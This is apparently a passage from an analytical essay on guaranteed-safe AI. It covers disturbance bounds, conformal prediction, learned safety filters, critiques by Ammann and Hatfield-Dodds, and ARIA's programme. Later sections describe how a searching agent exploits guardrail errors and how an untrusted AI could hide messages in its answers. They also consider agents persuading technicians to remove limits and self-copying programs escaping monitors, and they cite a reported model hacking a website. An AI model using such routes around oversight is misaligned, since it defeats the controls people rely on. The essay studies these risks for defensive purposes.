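Choi and colleagues replace the Hamiltonian, which here involves no disturbance, with the lower bound

Ĥ(*x*, ∇V) = max over *i* of [ ∇V · *r*ᵢ − L · |*x* − *x*ᵢ| · |∇V| ].

The bracket is the worst effect on V that the recorded control could have at *x*, and the maximum is the best of these worst cases across the records. Suppose the drone slowed at 3.5 m/s² under full braking at 3 m. With the constant of 2, full braking slows it at a rate of at least 2.5 m/s² at 2.5 m, but at 1 m the drone might speed up at 0.5 m/s². A record of half braking provides no evidence about full braking, because L limits how much the drone's response can change with the state, not with the control.

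Choi and colleagues use another game to prove that the resulting safe set lies inside the true one. The controller picks one of the recorded rates, and an opponent adds any error that L permits at that distance. If L is valid, the true error is one of the opponent's options, so the real system can do at least as well as it does in the game. The computed value therefore never exceeds the true V.

Engineers can also use what they already know about the system. They can replace the single constant with a separate limit on how much each state variable affects each rate. They can cap the rates themselves, as with the 3 m/s² limit above, and use exact equations where they are known. For example, the drone's height always changes at its vertical speed, so only the other equation needs data.

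### Expanding the safe set by experiment

The data can come from flights inside the safe set computed so far. Choi and colleagues begin with a small set of states in which a known backup controller keeps the system safe. They start short trials near the edge of the current safe set and run an arbitrary exploration policy under a safety filter. The new data usually enlarge the set, and the next round starts from the updated set. A drone that had measured 0.5 m/s² at 3 m could descend slowly to 1.5 m and measure again. If it again found 0.5 m/s², the two readings would cover the rest of a low-speed descent to the ground.

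The team tried this on a simulated XV-15, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and tilts its rotors forward to cruise. It had to keep its flight path within 15° of horizontal and stay above a minimum airspeed. After 20 rounds of one-second trials, the computed set covered 51.6% of the volume of the true safe set, and no trial had broken a limit. Only 4,294 of the 43,000 data points affected the final result.

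Those trials were safe, as the theorem predicts when the sensitivity limits are valid. Choi and colleagues estimated the limits from flight data in the publication that also supplied the simulator's aircraft model. Engineers testing a new aircraft would need the limits before the first trial, but they wouldn't have flight data from conditions they hadn't yet explored.

Even a correct constant can make the method very cautious. In *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction*, Oh, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the method on a system with two state variables, using 50 exact observations and a constant computed from the true dynamics, and it recovered 11.4% of the true safe set. Their own version, which assumes a Gaussian process prior instead of a constant, recovered 92.4% with a smooth kernel and 57.0% with a rougher one, and its sets also lay inside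 the true one. They attribute the method's caution to its use of a single constant, which has to cover the steepest change anywhere in the state space. In the drone's case, a turbulent layer near the ground would determine the limit for the calm air above it.

### Why data can refute the constant but not confirm it

Two readings can show that a constant is too low. If the downdraft is 0.5 m/s² at 3 m and 2 m/s² at 2.5 m, it changes by at least 3 m/s² per metre somewhere in between, so the constant of 2 is too low.

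No set of readings can show that a Lipschitz constant is high enough. Suppose the drone takes readings every 10 cm and neighbouring ones never differ by more than 0.1 m/s². The steepest slope between readings is then at most 1 m/s² per metre, but a narrow gust could rise and fall between two readings. The steepest observed slope is never greater than the true constant and is often smaller, so using it as the constant can make the safety bounds too narrow. Estimates of a function's norm from finite data had the same bias. Oh and colleagues call a valid Lipschitz bound "hard to certify from finite data", and report that a recent extension of the method to noisy readings and bounded disturbances still needs one.

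Noise makes even refutation less certain. If each reading can be wrong by 0.2 m/s², two readings 10 cm apart can differ by 0.4 m/s² in uniform air, which looks like a slope of 4 m/s² per metre.

An engineer could double the steepest observed slope, but the proof would then depend on doubling being enough. A physical argument is better. The drone's rotors average the air across their whole span, so a gust a few centimetres wide hardly changes their total thrust, whether or not it was measured. This kind of argument doesn't work when the dynamics jump. If one of the drone's legs catches on a wire, the force on the drone changes almost at once, and any constant large enough to allow for this would be too large to be useful.

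### A bound from 99 descents

*Conformal prediction* derives a bound from past errors without a prior or a Lipschitz constant. Suppose the engineer flies 99 descents, braking at a cautious 8 m each time, and records the strongest downdraft in each. The largest of the 99 is 1.2 m/s², which the engineer adopts as D.

The method assumes that the 99 descents and the next one are *exchangeable*, meaning that their joint probability would be the same in any order, as it is for independent draws from one unchanging distribution. The next descent is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so the probability that it has the strongest downdraft is at most 1 in 100. The bound D = 1.2 therefore holds throughout the next descent with probability at least 0.99.

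The bound holds for any distribution of downdrafts. Because each descent contributes only its maximum, the bound also allows gusts within a descent to depend on one another in any way, and it covers the whole flight at once.

But the 0.99 is an average over all the sets of 99 descents the engineer might have flown. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023) gives the full distribution of coverage. In this case, if no two descents tie, the bound's true coverage is below a level *c* with probability *c*⁹⁹. About 37% of engineers who followed the procedure would get a bound with less than 99% coverage, and 5% would get one with less than 97%. An engineer who wants 95% confidence in a single bound can therefore claim only 97% coverage.

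The figure also applies only to a single new descent. If the engineer flies another 99, the strongest downdraft of all 198 is equally likely to be in either set of 99, so there is a 50% chance that at least one new descent exceeds D. Even if the wind was mild every time, 99 descents can't support a claim stronger than 99%. A claim of 99.9% requires 999 descents.

### Testing a learned safe set

Control engineers developed a similar method called *scenario optimisation*. They choose the best design that satisfies every sampled case, perhaps after discarding a few, and then bound how often that design will fail on new cases. Lin and Bansal prove that the most widely used form of conformal prediction, which sets aside data for calibration, reduces to a scenario problem.

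They use both methods to check safe sets computed by neural networks. They draw N states at random from the learned set, simulate the learned controller from each one, and count the failures *k*. They then find an ε for which

Σ C(N, *i*) · ε*ⁱ* · (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻*ⁱ* ≤ β,

where the sum runs from *i* = 0 to *k* and C(N, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* of the N states. The left side is the probability of seeing *k* failures or fewer if a fraction ε of the set is unsafe. With confidence of at least 1 − β, the unsafe fraction is no larger than ε.

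Lin and Bansal tested the method on three simulated cars that had to avoid one another, a system with nine state variables. An earlier version of the method accepted only sets in which no sampled state failed. Allowing some failures enlarged the certified set by about 45% and lowered the guaranteed safe fraction only from 99.999% to 99.974%. They set β to 10⁻¹⁶, so an unlucky sample is not a practical concern.

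The simulations used the same equations of motion as the training, with no disturbance, so the result covers errors in the network but not in the equations. The unsafe fraction of states is also not the same as the failure rate in use. A safety filter lets the system run up to the boundary of the safe set, where a small error in the learned value can make an unsafe state look safe, so the system may enter the unsafe 0.026% of states much more often than random sampling does.

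### A million miles without a failure

The same formula applies to test records of real vehicles. With no failures, it reduces to (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β, which gives ε ≈ 3/N at 95% confidence.

If a car drives a million miles without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about three per million miles. A car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37% chance of completing a million without any, and a car that averages three has a 5% chance. To support a claim of less than one failure per million miles at the same confidence level, a company would need three million miles without a failure. A single failure in the first million would raise the upper limit to about 4.7 per million miles.

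All this assumes that each mile is an independent trial under unchanging conditions. Miles on dry suburban roads provide little evidence about safety in snow. After a software update, the count of test miles restarts at zero unless somebody can show that the changes don't affect safety.

### When the controller changes

Using a bound can invalidate it. In the 99 calibration descents, the drone braked at 8 m, met downdrafts of at most 1.2 m/s², and never went below 5 m. With D = 1.2, the worst-case calculation lets it brake at 2.86 m. It will then fly through air below 5 m that it never sampled, so its next descent is not exchangeable with the 99 calibration descents.

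In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) study the harder case in which the surroundings react to the controller. A car predicts a pedestrian's path and stays outside a tube around it, whose radius is set by conformal prediction. When the tube is wide, the car keeps its distance and the pedestrian hardly deviates from the predicted path, so a narrow tube seems sufficient based on the data. But when the car uses the narrow tube, it passes closer, and the pedestrian steps aside and leaves the tube.

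Their remedy is to collect new data under each plan and add a margin before switching to the next one. The margin is the most that the change of plan could move the pedestrian. Let *r* be the current radius, *q* the radius that the new data support, and κ the most that the pedestrian's path can shift, in metres, for each metre by which the radius changes. If *q* is smaller than *r*, the next radius is

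(*q* + κ*r*)/(1 + κ).

With *r* = 2 m, *q* = 0.8 m and κ = 0.5, the car may shrink the tube to 1.2 m but not yet to 0.8 m. The formula requires κ to be less than 1, and the first radius must already be safe.

In a simulation with 1,000 runs per plan, the corrected tubes contained the pedestrian's path at least the target 90% of the time, and their radius settled at about 0.78 m. When the car recalibrated without the margin, coverage fell to nearly zero in the early rounds and recovered only after the plan stopped changing. Coverage also ended near zero when the car calibrated the radius once and then kept it fixed. A second simulation, with a quadcopter flying among five others, was a weaker test because no rule led to collisions. The other quadcopters had apparently learned in training to avoid them.

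The margin depends on Lipschitz constants for the car's motion and for the pedestrian's reactions, so a bound from test samples also needs smoothness assumptions once the controller changes. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues let users estimate the pedestrian's sensitivity from data, but the estimate can be too low if the data don't include the pedestrian's sharpest reactions.

Other methods also need some limit on the change. *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (2024) uses a robust form of conformal prediction that allows the next run to come from a different distribution. In the simplest version, if the new controller changes the probability of any event by at most 0.05, the drone's coverage can fall from 0.99 to no lower than 0.94, but the engineer has to justify the 0.05. Adaptive methods avoid such a limit by adjusting the bound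 as errors arrive, but *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) notes that they generally fail to give probabilistic guarantees for control.

### Reachability in a model learned from images

For many tasks, nobody can write down the state variables. A robot that pulls blocks from a wooden tower, for example, has only camera images, and "the tower is about to fall" has no simple formula. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy instead ran the reachability calculation inside a learned world model. One network compresses each image into a list of numbers called a *latent state*, another predicts the next latent state from the robot's action, and a classifier trained on labelled examples identifies failures. The value function and safety filter work as before, but on latent states.

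The model can be wrong about situations missing from its training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a model whose training data never showed a simulated car entering a certain forbidden region. The model predicted that if the car drove in, it would jump to a safe place elsewhere, so the filter treated driving in as harmless.

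They treat unfamiliarity itself as a failure. They train several networks to predict the next latent state and measure how much the predictions disagree, after subtracting the random variation that each network predicts. If the disagreement *u* exceeds a threshold ε, the transition counts as a failure, like a fallen tower. The safety margin becomes the smaller of the classifier's margin and a multiple of ε − *u*. Because the reachability calculation accounts for future states, the filter steers the robot away from unfamiliar situations before it reaches them.

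Seo and colleagues use conformal prediction to set the threshold ε. For each recorded trajectory held out of training, they find the level of disagreement that all but a small share of its steps stay below. With 99 such trajectories and a target of 95%, ε is the 95th smallest of these levels. A new trajectory from the same distribution then has at least a 95% chance of staying below ε on all but the same small share of its steps.

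This guarantee limits false alarms, but it gives no probability that the filter will catch a dangerous situation the model has never seen. If the networks always agreed, even when they were wrong, the guarantee would still hold, but the filter would never detect anything unfamiliar.

The evidence that the filter catches real hazards is therefore experimental. In one simulation, the training data contained no failures, and the calibrated filter recognised 95% of the unsafe states. Raising the threshold by 0.3 cut this to 43%. In another simulation, run from 1,000 random starting positions, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one.

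| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Earlier latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| With calibrated disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| With disagreement and random variation combined | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The new filter halved the failures, but one attempt in five still failed. When the filter did not subtract the random variation, it prevented slightly more failures but left many more tasks unfinished.

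Seo and colleagues also trained the system on 720 recordings of a real arm playing Jenga, 90 of which ended in failure. When they replayed 50 action sequences that had brought the tower down, the new filter prevented more collapses than the earlier one. They state that the statistical guarantee covers only the detector, not the whole filter, and that the model can also be wrong in situations classified as familiar. The detector's guarantee applies to trajectories like those in the recordings, but a filter that overrides 38% of a robot's actions will produce different trajectories.

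## Where bounds could come from in an open-ended world

Every bound so far has limited something engineers could name, such as a downdraft or a pedestrian's path. Suppose the delivery company hands its whole service to a general AI agent, which plans the flights, writes and installs software, negotiates with suppliers and messages customers. The safety specification is that nobody gets hurt. The proof would have to use a set that contains everything the weather, the software and the people might do, including what they do because of the agent.

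### What happens to each assumption

A variable that matters may be missing from the state. The drone's model includes only height and speed, but a wide enough disturbance bound covers braking lost to ice on the rotors, even if nobody thought of ice. A child standing under the drone doesn't affect the braking, so no value of *d* can represent the danger. A landing that injures the child can therefore stay within the disturbance bound and count as safe in the proof. Realizability fails if no theory includes the missing variable and the variable affects what the drone observes. A credal set can include the people on the ground and leave their movements unconstrained. The set then contains the true distribution, but the upper probability of an injury is 1 for every landing.

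People and other programs also respond to the agent's policy. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of human drivers who drive more aggressively around autonomous vehicles once they get used to them, which would undermine a safety record from earlier test drives. Similarly, customers might keep clear of the first hundred drones and walk under the next thousand. This invalidates any disturbance bound or credal set that engineers estimated from behaviour under the old policy, because the new flights are no longer exchangeable with the old ones. A disturbance bound that covers every possible reaction still holds, since the opponent in the reachability game already sees the controller's current move. Realizability becomes much harder to satisfy, because the true theory has to give the right probabilities for how everyone would respond to whatever the agent does, including people and programs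 that are trying to predict the agent. Infra-Bayesian agents allow for this by evaluating whole policies, but the actual reactions must still lie within one of their hypotheses.

A small error in the model can matter a great deal when an agent searches through many plans. Suppose a guardrail wrongly approves one dangerous plan in a thousand. If the agent proposed a single dangerous plan at random, the guardrail would stop it 99.9% of the time. If the agent tries 5,000 dangerous plans and the guardrail's mistakes are independent, the probability that at least one gets through is 99.3%. The agent may propose such plans without intending harm, because it is looking for efficient plans and some are efficient because they skip a precaution that the model doesn't represent.

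A disturbance bound that holds in every state is immune to this, however hard the agent searches. If the bound holds in only 99.9% of states, the search may lead the agent to the other 0.1%. An exact Bayesian average is also immune if the prior is right and the agent has no information that the guardrail lacks, since the average already accounts for all the evidence behind the agent's choice. The problem arises when realizability fails or when a network only approximates the posterior. A credal set has to contain the true distribution for every plan the agent might choose, because a search can find a plan for which it doesn't. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the same effect in safety specifications, where a measurable proxy for harm may track harm well in normal conditions but stop tracking it once a system optimises for the proxy.

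Agents also create unprecedented situations. If this agent fills the sky with drones, each will push air down onto those below it, but all the earlier wind readings came from drones flying alone. A bound of D = 1 m/s² can then be false even though every earlier reading supported it. Realizability fails if every theory describes only the air around a single drone. The true distribution leaves the credal set if strong downdrafts, which used to affect one descent in a hundred, now affect one in ten. A limit on how much thrust a weak motor can lose would be more likely to remain true, because its cause doesn't depend on the number of drones.

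A worst-case bound can survive all of this, but only if there is a reason for it to hold in conditions nobody has sampled.

### Models derived from physics

The laws of physics are the most ambitious source of such a reason. In the classification of world models by Dalrymple and colleagues, level 4 requires a proof that the model is a sound abstraction of those laws. Leaving probabilities aside, this means that each real state, down to the positions of the molecules, corresponds to one or more abstract states. Whenever the real system can step from one state to another, every abstract state for the second must be reachable, in one step of the abstract model, from some abstract state for the first.

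Applying this rule repeatedly shows that the abstract model can reach everything the real system can. If each real accident corresponds to at least one abstract accident, and the verifier proves that the abstract model never reaches an abstract accident, the real system never has an accident.

Suppose an engineer divides the drone's height into 50 cm cells and time into 0.1-second steps. A drone descending at 4 m/s falls 40 cm in one step, so it either stays in its cell or enters the next one down. The abstract model must allow both at every step, so it allows a drone that never descends and one that drops a whole cell each time, at 5 m/s. Like the six-second closure in the valve model, the faster drone makes the proof harder but doesn't invalidate it.

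Dalrymple and colleagues argue that current physical theories are completely accurate in certain domains, since effects such as quantum gravity appear irrelevant to today's AI systems. They would also have the specification require that the system never leave the domain where the theories are known to be accurate, which the verifier must then prove too. For example, if a model of a drone's rotors is valid only for descents slower than 10 m/s, the engineer can treat reaching 10 m/s as a failure, like hitting the ground. The reachability calculation then finds the states from which the drone can stay within the model's domain.

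Models of this kind work for machines in surroundings that engineers know or control. Dalrymple and colleagues cite aircraft controllers as a case where people have written adequate models by hand. For anything much larger, deriving the model from basic physics takes an immense amount of computation. They suggest building it in layers, the way scientists approximate a fluid as molecules, molecules as atoms, and atoms as elementary particles.

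Physics alone gives no useful bound on whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws. Dalrymple and colleagues concede this in a footnote and would infer those facts from data, allowing for both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty. Inferring them this way raises the problems described in the earlier sections again.

Critics have concentrated on biology. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the software developer Zac Hatfield-Dodds discusses a proposal to require proof that the products of DNA synthesis machines are safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds estimates that this would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The proof would involve quantum chemistry, and biologists don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does.

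Ammann replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be accurate without being exact. One critique held that predicting how dangerous a virus is would require simulating an entire human body at the molecular level. She agrees that this would be necessary to predict how often a patient will cough. To guarantee that the virus can't infect anyone, though, it would be enough to pair each protein the virus codes for with each protein on the surface of human cells, and show by simulation that no pair lets the virus in. Each simulation would cover a patch of cell membrane with a radius of about 100 nanometres. Because the test is an over-approximation, it would also reject some helpful gene therapies.

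This is a good example of replacing an impossible prediction with a smaller sufficient condition. Ammann says that her wider scheme for biological defence, which builds on it, is too hard for current capabilities. The condition also covers only one route to harm. For example, a DNA sequence might code for a toxin that bacteria release outside human cells. The list of surface proteins would also have to include every variant that people carry. The simulations can't establish that the lists of routes and proteins are complete, so someone would have to justify that separately.

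### Models that allow a whole class of human behaviour

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and easy to interpret, and note that such a model would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence. They suggest giving up accuracy and having the world model specify a set of possible behaviours for each person, some of which may be random. The verifier then has to prove safety for every behaviour in the set.

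A simple physical limit is sometimes enough to provide a bound. Suppose a drone needs two seconds to climb out of reach after it detects somebody approaching. No human runs faster than about 12.5 m/s, so if the nearest person is more than 25 m away, nobody on foot can get under the drone in time. The bound holds even for people who are careless, hostile or have learned to predict the drone. It doesn't cover cyclists, so the engineer has to include bicycles in the model or put up a fence.

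Large numbers of people can also be easier to model than individuals. Ammann considers electrical grids a good fit for guaranteed-safe AI, but considers problems that depend on the behavior of particular individuals a poor fit unless something like the law of large numbers lets engineers ignore individual differences. Suppose 10,000 households each have a 5% chance of running a 3 kW kettle at a given moment. If they act independently, about 500 kettles are on, and 610 would be five standard deviations above the average. Supplying 610 kettles takes about 1.8 MW. If the model instead allows any combination of households to run their kettles, the grid has to be able to supply all 10,000 at once, which takes 30 MW.

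The smaller bound depends on households using their kettles independently, and the agent can change that. If it messages every household that electricity will be free at eight o'clock, thousands of them may switch on their kettles together. An engineer who anticipated such messages could forbid them and keep the smaller bound.

A set that includes everything a person could do gives no useful bound when the danger lies in what a message leads someone to do. A person could do something harmful after any message or none, so the upper probability of harm is 1 for every message and also if the agent sends nothing. Comparing the outcome with what would have happened without the agent doesn't help either. The set includes a person who is harmless if left alone and violent after a polite greeting, so the greeting might raise the probability of harm from 0 to 1. To get a smaller number, the engineer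 has to exclude some reactions, which requires knowing something about psychology.

A commenter on Ammann's post asked how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. Ammann had already conceded part of this point in the post, where she says she doesn't consider guaranteed-safe AI a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain for a formal specification of safety.

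### Limits on what the agent can reach or move

Engineers can also create a bound instead of discovering one. Suppose the agent may adjust the drone's braking in flight, but a simple circuit between the agent and the motors limits the adjustment to 0.5 m/s². The engineer can then treat the agent as a disturbance. Adding a downdraft of up to 1 m/s² gives D = 1.5 m/s² and a stopping height of 3.2 m. The size and opacity of the agent's neural network don't affect the proof, which relies only on the circuit to limit the agent's adjustments.

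This approach also changes the problem of DNA synthesis. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the framework paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, replied to the critics in a comment on Ammann's post. He said that a biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the machine would have to be incapable of making anything else. The proposal, he explained, had never been for a machine to work out which sequences are safe. The proof therefore has to show only that the machine cannot make sequences outside the board's list.

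Dalrymple and colleagues list similar near-term goals, such as AI chips that provably work only in a certain place or for a limited time. Software provides some of the best evidence that such limits can work. According to ARIA, formally verified components such as the seL4 microkernel, a small operating-system core, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

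Engineers can limit information as well as motion. An untrusted AI system that proposes a flight schedule might hide a message in its choice among equally good schedules. Ammann suggests requiring proof that the proposed solution is correct and that it is the only correct one. The system can then only give that answer or decline, so it can transmit at most one bit per problem. If 1,023 schedules were acceptable, it would have 1,024 options, including declining, and could transmit ten bits. Still, one bit a day adds up to 365 bits in a year, enough for about 45 characters of text. The limit also doesn't help if the one correct schedule is dangerous in a way the specification overlooked.

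Built-in limits give no useful bound when an agent can cause the harm through a channel it is allowed to use. An agent that can only send emails can't control the motors directly, but it can ask a technician to remove the circuit that limits them. What it can bring about then depends on what people will do for it, which nobody knows how to bound.

The limit may also be weaker than its designers believe. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs left out. They propose extending the proofs to the hardware, starting with simple sensors, memory chips and processors that provably meet their specifications and reveal tampering, and combining these into larger systems. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic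 models were involved in security incidents during testing, and an OpenAI model bypassed safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website.

The circuit and the list of sequences are still much easier to defend than a bound on the weather or on human behaviour, because people designed them and can ask others to try to defeat them. But they protect only against harms that pass through the part of the world they control.

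### Monitoring with a retreat to safety

If nobody can justify a bound in advance, the system can watch for signs that the bound is wrong. The quadrotor that stopped relying on its model when its readings left their expected range did this for one measured quantity. Dalrymple and colleagues want such monitoring for guaranteed-safe AI generally. They add that switching a system off isn't always safe, since a moving self-driving car needs a controller, so the system needs a trustworthy backup that can bring it to a safe state. For a car, they suggest that the backup should have fewer safety requirements and rest on weaker assumptions about its surroundings.

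Ammann describes one such design, the black-box simplex architecture. It has an advanced controller that nobody fully trusts and a simple backup. The verifier only checks, over a couple of steps at a time, that the backup could still take over, so it doesn't need to prove that the advanced controller is safe over a whole flight.

A drone descending at 4 m/s with D = 1 needs 2.67 m to stop under full braking, which is its backup. Suppose a step lasts 0.1 seconds and the advanced controller holds the drone's speed. At 3.5 m, two more steps would take the drone to 2.7 m, where the backup can still stop it, so the descent continues. One step later, at 3.1 m, two more steps would take it to 2.3 m, too low for the backup to stop it. The system therefore allows one more step and switches to the backup at 2.7 m.

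The check is short because the 2.67 m figure already accounts for the backup's long-term safety. That figure comes from the disturbance bound, so the architecture still requires a bound on the downdraft, even though it no longer has to predict the advanced controller.

Monitoring suits a case like the table-tennis robot that Ammann cites. Google DeepMind trained it entirely in a simulation, where three extra springs represented the soft rubber on the bat. Nobody has certified how much the springs' behavior can differ from that of real rubber. Ammann suggests that a monitor could compare the ball's flight with the prediction and switch to a backup controller if they differed. The arm can presumably just stop, and the robot would lose only a point if the warning came late.

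The delivery agent's mistakes may be impossible to undo. Suppose it releases a program that copies itself to other computers, doubling every ten minutes, and the monitor raises the alarm after an hour. By then there are 64 copies, and switching off the agent stops none of them. There may be no safe state to return to once a message has gone out or a secret has become public. The monitor may never raise the alarm if the harm affects something it doesn't measure. For example, the monitor's readings won't change if customers gradually stop looking up when a drone arrives.

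Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest letting a system run only for a limited time, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. A shorter horizon makes the proof easier and leaves fewer steps at which the model can go wrong. But the horizon has to cover the effects of the agent's actions, not just the period when it acts, since software the agent installs during a one-week permit may run for years.

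Run-time monitoring is useful even when there is a guarantee, because the guarantee is conditional on the world model and the monitor tests that condition. One commenter on Ammann's post, who had been offered co-authorship of the framework paper, called monitoring an excellent idea but pointless for anybody who believed there was a guarantee, which isn't quite right. But when a monitor would react only after an irreversible error, it can't make up for a false bound, and the proof has to rely on the model alone.

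### Whether the world is too complex to model

The same commenter called the claim that non-vacuous sound over-approximations are feasible "risible". A model in which anything can happen is sound but vacuous, because it rules nothing out. It is also easy to write a model that excludes harm if the model doesn't have to be sound. The dispute is over whether engineers can find models that include the world's true behavior and still rule out enough to prove something.

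The commenter also accused advocates of pointing to well-understood, closed domains when they discuss feasibility, but calling for rigorous guarantees for current or near-future AI when they argue for importance. Ammann does limit her claims to domains with solid science and without chaotic dynamics, such as supply chains. She expects that many such narrow applications, produced by a common workflow, could add up to wide coverage. But these applications would then affect one another. If one agent runs the power grid and another runs the drones, each is a disturbance in the other's model. A power cut that is safe in the grid's model may black out a landing site in a way that the drones' model excludes.

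Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world may be too complex or chaotic to model accurately enough, even in principle. Part of their answer is that a model can include its own uncertainty, so that a less reliable model gives a weaker guarantee. This avoids overstating the guarantee, but the guarantee can still be too weak to use, as in the example of the person who might do anything after a greeting.

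They also reply that the objection applies to every safety strategy, since any strategy relies on some beliefs about the world. A formal model at least makes those beliefs explicit. They conclude that if no model is accurate enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, then presumably nothing can ensure it.

This is a good reply to anyone who claims to have a method without assumptions. Testers assume that deployment will resemble their tests, and even an expert's list of threats is an informal world model. But strategies differ greatly in how much they assume. The limiting circuit needs an assumption about one circuit, while a guarantee that nobody gets hurt, as Dalrymple and colleagues define it, needs a model of every relevant future effect of the agent and its environment. If no adequate model exists, nobody can certify safety, but other strategies can still make accidents rarer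 without proving a bound on them.

Hatfield-Dodds accepts that formal verification has a place among other methods, but objects that a world model and a verifier only move the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spent that effort asking directly which dangers concern them and why each would or wouldn't occur. Omohundro, by contrast, argues that powerful AI systems are likely to find and exploit every vulnerability, so a complex system without a proof of safety is probably unsafe. If he is right, proofs are necessary, but the assumptions behind them are no easier to justify.

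The most interesting reply from Dalrymple and colleagues is that sufficiently accurate world models must be possible if AI can become dangerous by carrying out complicated plans with high reliability. Many scenarios in which people lose control of AI assume this ability, and a system could hardly have it without understanding the world well.

The argument has some force against the claim that the world is unpredictable. It also has the advantage that the verifier only has to predict the results of the plan it is checking, and can reject plans whose results are hard to predict. If an AI system can foresee what its plan will do, it may be able to help people foresee it too.

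But reliable success doesn't require accurate prediction. The vehicle that corrected its position after each step never got more than 1 unit from its target, although its controller couldn't predict any of the errors. A capable agent can work the same way, by trying something, observing the result and adjusting. It may be very likely to reach its goal even though no one, including the agent, can predict what it will do on the way or what side effects its actions will have.

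Carrying out a dangerous plan also requires different knowledge from proving safety. The plan needs only one route that works, while a worst-case proof has to cover everything that could go wrong. Similarly, a burglar needs to know of one open window, but the homeowner needs to know that every window is shut and that none has been overlooked.

Suppose a neural network predicts the downdraft, and in a million descents its error never exceeds 0.5 m/s². This shows only that larger errors are rare under similar conditions, and the agent may choose routes where the network is less accurate. People can check the arithmetic of a proof that uses 0.5 m/s² as its disturbance bound, but they can't tell by inspecting the network whether the bound is true.

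Predictive skill could still lead to a bound that people can check, if the AI system can explain why it predicts so well. For example, it might discover that the shape of a valley limits the wind at its floor, and derive the limit from assumptions that a meteorologist can test. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a policy that plays chess well, so a readable model of the world may be easier to obtain than a readable description of a capable agent. But chess has complete written rules, and Dalrymple and colleagues expect that there may be a fundamental trade-off between accuracy and interpretability in models of human behaviour. The more an AI system's dangerous plans depend on understanding people, the weaker its skill is as evidence that anyone could audit a model of what it will do.

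Ammann hopes to use AI to write models faster without trusting it blindly. Narrow systems would suggest parts of a model and produce counterexamples that surprise the human experts, who would remain responsible for the result. She opposes full automation because it would expose the model to the AI's mistakes or deliberate deception. Finding counterexamples is probably the most practical use of predictive skill, since a single realistic case outside a bound refutes it, and people can usually check a single case.

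### ARIA's programme

In its May 2026 thesis, ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme seeks a modelling language that can represent both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty. The language should also handle continuous, random and nondeterministic systems, including ones that contain neural networks, and let people combine models written in different styles. In one proof, an engineer could then describe sensor noise with a probability distribution and human behaviour with a set of possible actions without probabilities, though someone would still have to choose that set.

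ARIA no longer plans to fund a machine-learning team and has moved the £18m it had set aside for one into these tools. In a 2025 interview with ARIA, Dalrymple said he had come to expect that general AI systems would soon have many of the abilities the programme needed anyway. He had already thought it more likely than not that ARIA would find no team worth funding for that part of the programme.

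The thesis also drops part of the original political strategy. In the first version, ARIA hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a *gatekeeper*, a system that releases an output only after verifying it. ARIA now considers timely international agreement on this less likely, and aims instead to make society more resilient. Its programme page also says that events have falsified its hypothesis that high-risk AI with both civilian and military uses might not become openly available. This matters for the built-in limits as well, because a gatekeeper bounds only the systems that people put behind it, and an engineer who models the other agents in the world can't assume that they have gatekeepers too.

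The first applications are in cybersecurity, where ARIA is funding eight projects with £22m. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. One of Dalrymple's early candidates was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which now often send data over the internet instead of dedicated wires. ARIA's call for proposals requires machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions", and a separate team attacks each finished system.

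A threat model works much like a disturbance bound. It lists what an attacker can do, and the proof covers every attack on the list. For a firewall, the list can include every possible sequence of incoming data, because engineers know exactly what form the data can take. But it probably won't include an attacker phoning an employee and persuading them to switch the firewall off.

ARIA chose cybersecurity because the need is urgent and the potential for progress unusually strong, and Dalrymple also mentioned that results come faster in information technology. The move is therefore not evidence that bounds for open-ended settings are impossible. Success in cybersecurity would not show that they are possible either, since software comes with a precise description that people and weather lack. ARIA hopes to move on to systems such as energy networks and medical devices as the tools mature. For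 scientific models of subjects such as ecology and the economy, where the causes are uncertain, the thesis suggests that verifiers may have to check whether a model is consistent rather than correct.
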